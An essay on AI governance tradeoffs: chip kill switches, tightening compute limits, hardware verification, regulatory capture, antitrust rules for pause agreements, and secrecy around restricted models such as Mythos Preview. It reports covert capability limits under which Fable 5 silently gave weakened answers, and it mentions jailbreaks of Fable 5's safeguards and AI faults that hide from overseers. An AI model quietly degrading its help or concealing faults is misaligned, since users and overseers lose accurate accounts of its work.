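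Hackers are another danger. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned in 2010 that remote off switches in household electricity meters would give an enemy a way to cut off a country's power. Hackers who stole the keys used to sign permits for chips could also issue permits to a project that was supposed to stop, which could undo the protection against misaligned AI.

Petrie and others suggest requiring consent from several parties. Suppose five governments hold the keys for signing permits that chips need to run. If a permit needs all five signatures, no government can license a dangerous project alone, but any of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If it needs only three, a shutdown requires three refusals, but any three governments can license a dangerous project over the objections of the other two. The chips could instead run until several parties ordered them to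 stop, but an owner might block the order by disconnecting them from the network.

Nvidia has publicly opposed built-in kill switches. In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* said that the company's chips did not have them and should not, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* quotes the company calling such controls a "gift to hackers." Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers may not want chips that another government can turn off, but its security argument is still a good one. The company's later move towards location checks doesn't contradict this argument, because a tool that only reports a chip's location needs no off switch.

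China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia shortly before that statement. According to a report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator claimed that American experts had revealed tracking and remote shut-off in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied it. But Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. Foreign buyers may still be worried, even though a tracker in a shipment is different from a switch inside a chip.

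A remote switch in American chips also has no effect on anyone who uses other chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the decision to sell H200s to China did not appear to weaken China's drive to make its own chips. Fear of a remote switch would give China another reason to continue, and every buyer who moved to other chips would reduce the number the switch could reach.

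### Are chips like uranium?

Supporters of strict controls often compare compute with uranium. Sastry and colleagues think the comparison is imperfect but encouraging. Enriching uranium and training a frontier model both take large, expensive facilities, and both can serve peaceful or dangerous ends. Inspections and export controls have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states small, although North Korea still built a bomb. Chips may be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the main group of nuclear exporters watches has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

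The blogger thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that the comparison with uranium fails on the most important point, the surveillance that control requires. Uranium has only two main uses, making electricity and making bombs. Inspectors can track it into a power station and account for it there without needing to know what people do with the electricity. A chip is a general-purpose tool, so controlling its use closely requires watching the people who use it.

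Uranium's composition also indicates its purpose. Most nuclear power stations use uranium in which 3% to 5% of the atoms are of the type that splits easily, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. A chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has forecast the weather. Anyone who obtains a leaked model's weights can also skip the expensive training, whereas knowing how to design a bomb is of little use without the nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues mention researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

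Nvidia's statement against kill switches lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar, casino machines and game consoles among the things that contain its chips. The list exaggerates how far controls on frontier AI would have to reach, because most of these machines don't need the chips used in large AI data centres. But hospitals, banks and students use those chips too. They may all rent time in the same data centre, and a regulator who inspected the work done there could see what each of them was doing.

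thedavidsj has professional expertise in AI workloads and played a leading role in advising the American government on chip export controls. After spending many months looking for a way to pick out only the excessively risky uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, thedavidsj concluded that there was probably none. The essay accepts some export controls and identity checks on customers. It opposes tight control of the world's compute, which thedavidsj thinks would probably create a larger risk than it removed, because whoever ran the system could use it to make an authoritarian government permanent.

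This argument from thedavidsj is much stronger against some controls than others. An inspector can count 50,000 chips in a building without learning anything about the work they do, and a rule that applies only to the largest data centres directly affects few organisations. The argument's strength therefore depends on how strict the controls have to become.

### Why a fixed limit has to tighten

Carlsmith's estimates of how soon a smaller project would catch up with a paused leader follow from a formula. If the compute required for a given capability halves every *h* months, a project with a fraction *f* of the leader's compute catches up after *h* × log₂(1/*f*) months. With a halving time of eight months, a project with 10% of the compute would catch up in about 27 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues (December 2025), estimates that the compute required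 falls to a sixth each year, which means it halves every 4.6 months. At that rate, even a project with 1% of the compute would catch up in about 31 months.

These figures are uncertain. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a 2024 estimate of 8.4 months for the halving time, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 13 months. Over that range, the project with 10% of the compute would need 18 to 43 months. The formula also assumes that the project can learn or rediscover the best methods and doesn't obtain more chips.

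Suppose governments stop all training runs above 10²⁶ operations and want to keep everyone below the capability that a run of that size could reach when the limit took effect. They would have to lower the limit as methods improved. The figures in the last column below are for an H100 running at 30% of its top speed, which Sastry and colleagues also assume in a similar calculation.

| Limit on training (operations) | When it is needed, if compute halves every eight months | When it is needed, with a sixfold yearly gain | H100 chips that could reach it in a month |
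|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | At the start | At the start | 130,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 27 months | 15 months | 13,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 53 months | 31 months | 1,300 |
| 10²³ | 80 months | 46 months | 130 |

Only a few organisations have 130,000 such chips in one place. But 130 would fit in a few cabinets, and many universities and companies have good reasons to own that many. To enforce a limit that low, inspectors would have to visit ordinary computer rooms and find out which users were training large models. With newer chips, even fewer would be needed. Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave small-scale computing alone, which makes their version of control tolerable. A government that tried to hold capability at a fixed level for many years would eventually have to control small-scale computing too.

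Falling costs are less worrying without a pause. Larger runs still produce better models, so the leading developers stay ahead of small projects, and Sastry and colleagues suggest using the stronger models to build defences against what small projects can do. A pause weakens this argument because the leaders stop advancing while everyone else catches up.

Carlsmith notes that a pause might also slow the improvement in methods. Some discoveries appear only in large training runs, and secretive companies would publish fewer of theirs. If the halving time doubled to 16 months, the project with 10% of the compute would need 53 months instead of 27. But developers who could not use more compute would have more reason to use it efficiently, although they already have strong reasons to. Governments could also restrict research on efficiency, but that would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds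 much more frightening than controls on compute.

Controls on chips are therefore better at restricting AI development for a few years than indefinitely. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reaches a similar view of export controls and advises governments not to treat chips as a permanent chokepoint. A few years might be enough if governments used a pause to solve the alignment problem, but if the problem took decades, they would have to choose between letting others catch up and monitoring far more people.

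### Checking without seeing the work

A stricter limit would intrude less if a regulator could learn only whether a training run broke the rules. Sastry and colleagues imagine a check that returns only yes or no. Arms control researchers have worked on the same problem with "information barriers", devices that examine a nuclear warhead and confirm what an agreement requires without revealing its design.

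Some of the components already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that H100 chips have counters for the operations they perform, the data they exchange and the power they use. The chips also have a protected mode that hides a customer's data from the machine's operator and can produce a signed record of the software that ran. Engineers built these features to improve performance and protect customers. It is much harder to secure them against a government that owns the chips, can open them and wants to cheat.

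Cryptographers have another method, the zero-knowledge proof, that shows a computation followed certain rules without revealing the data, but it is still slow. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced one output correctly. Training a frontier model takes far more computation than producing one output.

Complete systems remain proposals. The most ambitious is the guarantee processor in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, monitor the chip's work and verify or enforce compliance with agreed rules, such as a limit on total training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that such on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and no functional prototypes. *Verifying International Agreements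 on AI* (2025) also describes their hardware security problems as severe and unsolved, and therefore proposes combining the mechanisms with other layers of checking, including whistleblower protection. Even a successful design would take years to reach new chips, and the chips already in use would lack it.

A simpler option is to limit how fast chips can exchange data outside a small group, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers relatively promising. Small groups of chips could still run models for customers, but they would struggle to train one very large model together. The limit works without anyone looking at the data, and officials could not easily use it for spying or censorship. For short pauses, it may be risk-superior to monitoring workloads. But like any fixed limit, it would become less effective as training methods improve,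 because a small group of chips could eventually train a dangerous model by itself.

The guarantee processor avoids this weakness because its rules can change. But the same channel could deliver an update that lowers a training limit or one that makes the processor search for banned political speech. The proposal leaves open who would set the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Sastry and colleagues recommend laws that limit which controls regulators may use and what information they may request, and that let people challenge decisions in court. Engineers could support such laws by building the processor to reject any rule that requires information beyond the total amount of training, but they would have to decide on this before making the chips.

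## Rules that protect the leading companies

A safety rule can also give power to the leading companies by making it harder for others to compete with them. Small firms may be unable to afford compliance, or the largest firms may have helped write the rule. Companies that agree to slow down together may end up behaving like a cartel.

### Compliance costs and size thresholds

Much of the cost of obeying a safety rule is fixed. A developer has to hire lawyers, write a safety framework and pay auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If this costs $10 million a year, a company with $100 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. Unclear rules add to the smaller company's disadvantage. The investment firm a16z (2026) told the American competition agencies that an investigation can be extremely costly even for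 a company that has done nothing wrong, so small firms may give up useful activities altogether. a16z invests in start-ups and has an interest in saying so, but the calculation above does not depend on its claim.

American legislators have tried to spare small developers. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and impose most of their duties only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. California also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm cannot avoid these duties by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary.

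These thresholds probably protect most start-ups. Renting enough H100 chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost around $190 million at $2 per chip per hour. A company that can pay that can usually pay for a safety framework too.

But the company most likely to challenge the leaders is one growing past $500 million in revenue. With the $10 million cost above, a developer whose revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million would lose half the increase to compliance, and might prefer to sell itself to a larger firm. Such a sale seems unlikely under today's transparency laws, since the cost is only 2% of revenue. A licence that required months of testing before each release would be much harder on a company with a single product.

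The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. A start-up that trains such a model therefore has the same basic duties as Google, although the Act encourages simpler ways for small firms to comply. This is worse for competition than a rule with a revenue condition, but it may be better for safety, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue.

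### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

The American frontier AI laws are too new for economists to know much about their effect on competition. Economists know more about the effect of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how organisations use personal data since 25 May 2018.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and counting visitors. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of suppliers fell by 15% for users in the EU. The websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%.

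Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. A 17% rise would occur, for example, if a leader grew from 40% of a market to 49% while three equal rivals shrank from 20% each to 17%. The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, the group regulators watched most closely.

Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect until six months after. Every web technology supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share. Websites outside the law's reach also cut their use of suppliers, which makes it harder to find a comparison group the law did not affect.

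Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have abused people's data, but nobody can assess what was lost in the new apps that were never made.

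The GDPR applies to businesses of almost every size, so these results probably overstate the effect of a law covering only a few frontier developers. But one mechanism could carry over. A hospital choosing an AI supplier may pick the largest company because it seems the least likely to get into trouble with a regulator, even if the law exempts smaller ones.

Evidence that an AI rule entrenches the leading companies would include companies stopping just short of its threshold, small applicants waiting longer for approval than large ones, or investment in new AI developers falling more than investment in other software start-ups. A fall in the number of developers would be weaker evidence, because rising training costs could also drive companies out. With so few frontier developers, even the better signs might be hard to tell from chance. Regulators could at least record compliance costs and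 waiting times by company size from the start.

### Rules written with the industry's help

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. For example, between 1950 and 1974 the American agency that controlled airline routes and fares received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic airlines, and approved none.

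Safety standards can also protect leading companies. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit. The steel companies said plastic was a fire hazard, and some of them may have believed it. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which narrowly failed. A plastics maker sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988.

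AI regulators will depend especially on the companies they regulate because few outsiders understand frontier models. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, thinks laboratories should not write their own rules, but accepts that regulators need the laboratories' technical advice. He also worries that private testing firms could make the same mistake as credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis while taking money from the banks that sold them.

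*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that suggests a remedy. It compared factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors with factories whose auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund. The assigned auditors, whose work the researchers also checked, were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. Governments could assign evaluators to AI developers in a similar way, with larger companies paying more into the fund.

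OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reportedly plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, and critics fear it will exclude smaller competitors and developers who publish their models' weights (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Whether it does will depend on who can vote, and on whether a company can meet the standards without buying services from the founding companies.

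### When slowing down looks like a cartel

Competitors who agree to produce less can charge more, so American courts usually treat such agreements as illegal without hearing any justification. An agreement to pause AI development would have the same form. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an illegal agreement.

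Courts might not accept safety as a defence either. In 1978 a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards a pause triggered by a failed safety test, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

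Agreements between competitors are legally suspect for good reason. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, even though they had the technology. Their agreement restricted technical progress and made the air dirtier.

Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. He considers this the least likely in the near term. The competition agencies could instead publish guidance on what they will tolerate. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, most respondents opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance would help.

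### What the Schiff–Banks bill would permit

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a third option, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026. The bill includes the exemption for sharing safety information that news reports have described, and a second exemption that would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. Both exemptions cover a list of risks that includes foreign theft of models, help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off.

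| | Sharing information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Required purpose** | Reducing a listed risk, with at most an insubstantial part for other purposes | The same |
| **Notice to the Justice Department** | None | Written notice beforehand, which the government must keep from the public |
| **Explicit statement that price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts remain illegal** | Yes | No |

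Price fixing by AI companies would still be illegal despite the missing statement in the last row, because the second exemption covers only delays and limits on AI. It is less clear whether the exemption covers boycotts. Suppose the leading developers agreed not to sell a group of start-ups access to their strongest models, and said this was to prevent misuse. They could describe the agreement as a limit on the use of AI. The start-ups could sue, and the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. But the start-ups could not get the notice from the government.

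Companies would have to notify the Justice Department of a delay but would not need its approval. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and no expiry date for the exemption. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement would probably increase the listed risks overall. It could not stop a sincere and effective agreement just because the harm to competition was much larger than the gain in safety, although risk tradeoff analysis would require comparing the two.

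Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), written by people who helped develop the proposal, argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. It also argues that guidance alone would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law, and that official reviews of planned agreements often take months. As evidence that the present uncertainty does harm, it cites testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter the copying of their models.

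This evidence supports the exemption for sharing information better than the exemption for delays. The bill follows a 2015 law that protected companies sharing information about cyberattacks, but an agreement to withhold products can hurt customers far more than a shared warning can. The Forum also had no start-up members, so small developers might hear about a delay only after the large ones had agreed to it. Congress could pass the two exemptions separately and allow joint delays only for a fixed period and with the approval of an agency that had considered the effect on competition.

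By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

### Motive and effect

Amodei's call for pacing in September started a public dispute over the antitrust exemption. He asked the government to mediate between companies or to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Three days later Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

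Other critics came from left and right. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argued that Anthropic needed to keep its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue kept accelerating. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, said the plan would let dominant laboratories set the rules for everyone else. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

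Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. The rules he outlined in November would bind every frontier developer, including Anthropic, which had already adopted some of them. Anthropic had also said in the summer that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That would mean holding back its most profitable products, though it gives up nothing until its rivals accept the offer.

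None of this shows what Amodei wants, and knowing his motives would not settle whether his proposal is good. A rule can create a monopoly or save lives whether its supporters are sincere or greedy. Many of the critics have commercial interests too. Motives matter mainly when the public has to take a company's word for something, such as how dangerous an unreleased model is, and outside evaluators can reduce that dependence.

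The effect on competition depends more on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader is one year ahead of its nearest rival. If a rule caps capability at the leader's present level, the rival catches up after a year and the lead disappears. If the rule instead halves everyone's speed, the rival needs two years to reach the leader's present level, so the lead doubles. Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of progress, which would suit whichever company was ahead when they began. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would have much less reason to ask for a cap.

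### Would fewer developers be safer?

Market concentration could reduce the target risk if it eased the pressure to hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams that could each move faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, particularly when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

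Compliance costs would mostly remove developers who are far behind, and those developers put little pressure on the leaders. Two companies that are a month apart may race as hard as six companies would. A rule would have to remove one of the closest rivals, or keep the leaders from benefiting by rushing, to reduce racing much.

Airlines offer some evidence on whether competition makes companies careless. After Congress opened the American industry to new competitors in 1978, the rate of fatal accidents continued to fall. But Nancy Rose (1990) found that between 1957 and 1986 less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. Competition can therefore endanger safety by reducing profits, but strict safety regulation and better technology seem to have outweighed this effect for airlines. An airline also suffers quickly when its planes crash, whereas an AI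 developer might profit for years from a system with unnoticed faults.

Someone who thinks misalignment is very likely to cause a catastrophe might accept a monopoly if it made developers even slightly less hasty. But a safety test that every leading developer must pass before release could also reduce the pressure to rush, without forcing any of them out of the market, provided that the testers were independent and a small company could afford the test.

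## Secrecy and restricted access

Independent testers need access to a model, but many safety measures work by restricting access. Developers guard a model's weights against theft, limit which employees can reach them, and may offer the model only to vetted customers. Researchers who discover how to get past a model's safeguards have good reason not to publish instructions. A government may classify what it learns about a model or restrict access to the model under export law.

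Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made an early case for such secrecy in a 2016 email (excerpted in Willison, 2024). He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and AI improves very suddenly, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He added that sharing research was still the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment. Companies can have equally mixed reasons for secrecy, and outsiders usually can't tell how much of it is about safety.

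Access restrictions meant to prevent theft also keep out researchers who might find a fault the developer missed. Insiders still use capabilities that nobody else has, and few people could detect misuse.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them, with little human help. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar model.

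Anthropic therefore gave access to organisations that maintain important software. Its page on the programme, *Project Glasswing*, names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, some of them volunteers, and 75 had been patched. Some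 maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. This supports the decision to restrict the model, since a public release in April would have let attackers search for the same flaws while most were still unpatched.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat gained unauthorised access to the model on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's habits. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given month, the chance of a leak that month is about 10% with 1,000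 people and 63% with 10,000. Yet Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools to defend themselves.

### What outsiders could check

Several outside groups tested the model, including the research organisations METR and Epoch AI. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

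Most other people had to rely on published results. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not say how much better the model was at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching. On curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Someone with full access could settle the question by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget.

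Limited access also caused confusion about which version of the model people were discussing. Some testers had used an early version that was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the partners had a much stronger one. Sceptics who saw little difference between the two companies' models were partly relying on results from the weaker version.

Outsiders had even less evidence for a claim that bears directly on loss of control. Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, and the company had to judge whether AI was already greatly speeding up its research. It concluded that AI was not, partly because human researchers had made the advances behind the faster improvement. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence about the cause, but also the evidence it was least able to support in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave more detail to outside reviewers it had chosen, and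 readers of the system card had to trust the company and those reviewers.

### From restricted release to public release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal safety review. The public first got access to a model of the same class about 15 weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using Mythos Preview |
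| 7 April | About 50 partner organisations get access |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more partners, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5; partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both new models after a government order |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | The public gets Fable 5 back |
| November | The public gets Fable 5.2; vetted organisations get Mythos 5.2 |

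Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic explained at their launch. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology, pass them to a weaker model and notify the user. This gives the public most of the model's abilities but withholds the most dangerous ones. It also blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, which reduced those customers' privacy.

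Insiders benefit from having access to a model before its release. In a staff survey, Anthropic's technical employees estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as working without AI, although the company calculated that its overall research sped up less than twofold. A developer that kept such a model to itself for years could gain a large lead over everyone else.

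Fable 5 could also give deliberately weakened answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping developers who were likely to break its rules. It estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic. A hidden limit is harder to evade, since users don't know when to rephrase a request. But a researcher could waste weeks on bad advice, and nobody outside Anthropic could check whether it was hindering dangerous work or just its competitors. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics found the policy within hours, in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Jeremy Howard, who runs a non-profit AI research group, objected that the company would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering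 others.

### Secrecy by government order

On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to deny both new models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

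Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It blocked the technique, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic wanted the order to look mistaken, but officials had explained so little that outsiders could not easily judge for themselves. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

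In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht argues that such interventions will gradually move control of AI to the security agencies. He accepts that the dangers are real and expects governments to act on them. He is concerned that an executive order from June lets the National Security Agency help decide which models need review, and that the government plans to classify those decisions. Agencies could then claim that only they have the information needed to make policy. Even a voluntary review gives officials a chance to delay a release without formally forbidding it.

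The June order is mixed evidence for Leicht's view. It lasted less than three weeks, which suggests that a company can still get a bad decision reversed. But Anthropic also promised the government more access to future models before their release, which fits Leicht's prediction that officials will withdraw a harsh measure but keep some of the control they gained. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

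### Training AGI in secret

Anthropic restricted the use of Mythos Preview but published a long account of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries that a company could build AGI and tell almost nobody. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and a government shutdown. Secrecy would also get easier as AI did more of the research and fewer employees needed to know.

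A few dozen people would then have to make sure that the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, while in a hurry and with strong incentives to believe that all was well. Some faults cause an AI system to hide them, and Kokotajlo thinks a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its overseers. If the system were aligned, the same small group could use it to take over the government. He adds that the project's leaders would have reason to involve the president early, because a president who already knew the secret and had helped keep it might see a whistleblower as a traitor.

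Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make AI more dangerous by speeding up the race. He now expects rivals to go almost as fast as they can anyway, and the Chinese government to learn companies' secrets by spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He recommends that companies keep the weights secret but publish what their internal models can do and why they believe those models are safe, and let at least 10,000 outside researchers study the models under monitoring.

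The best argument for secrecy is that it protects a careful developer's lead, which gives the developer time for safety work. Suppose a company is nine months ahead and wants to spend six of them on safety tests. If its publications let rivals close half the gap, it has only four and a half months before they catch up. Just hearing that a method works can help a rival decide which research to fund. A company also can't make a method secret again after publishing it. Kokotajlo's point about spies is weaker for American companies, which probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

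The reasons for secrecy are strongest for weights, training methods and unpatched software flaws. Evidence about whether a system is safe usually helps a rival less, although test scores also reveal what is possible. The choice between protecting a small, careful team's lead and having more people check its work depends largely on how likely the team is to miss a fatal fault.

### American atomic secrecy after 1945

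The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone. It also created the Atomic Energy Commission, which both ran the weapons programme and decided what the public could know about it.

The secrecy came too late to protect the design of the first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physist on the Manhattan Project, had already given details of it to the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949, when the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for their first test. The commission protected the hydrogen bomb better. American scientists worked out the crucial design in 1951, and the public first saw a description of it in 1979. Other countries had to discover it for themselves. France took more than eight years after its first atomic test to do so, while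 China took less than three. Secrecy probably delayed some countries, but it did not stop any of the major powers.

Secrecy also hid misconduct. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the weapons programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, in most or all cases without their informed consent. In April 1947 a commission official wrote that documents about human experiments should be kept secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington State released radioactive iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production, without warning people living downwind.

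The Hanford release became public in 1986, after journalists and residents pressed the government for documents. The plutonium injections drew wide attention only in 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome named some of the patients. A presidential committee investigated, and in 1996, after all of the plutonium patients had died, the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people injected with radioactive substances.

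Experts working in secret also made dangerous errors. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A larger group of physicists might have caught the mistake.

Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, think AI is already worse than nuclear weapons were in one respect. Independent scientists understood enough nuclear physics to challenge the government, whereas few people outside the leading companies know how the best AI systems are made. On the other hand, millions of people use AI models and can report what goes wrong, which was never true of nuclear weapons. That advantage disappears if a company keeps its strongest model to itself.

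### What disclosure laws require

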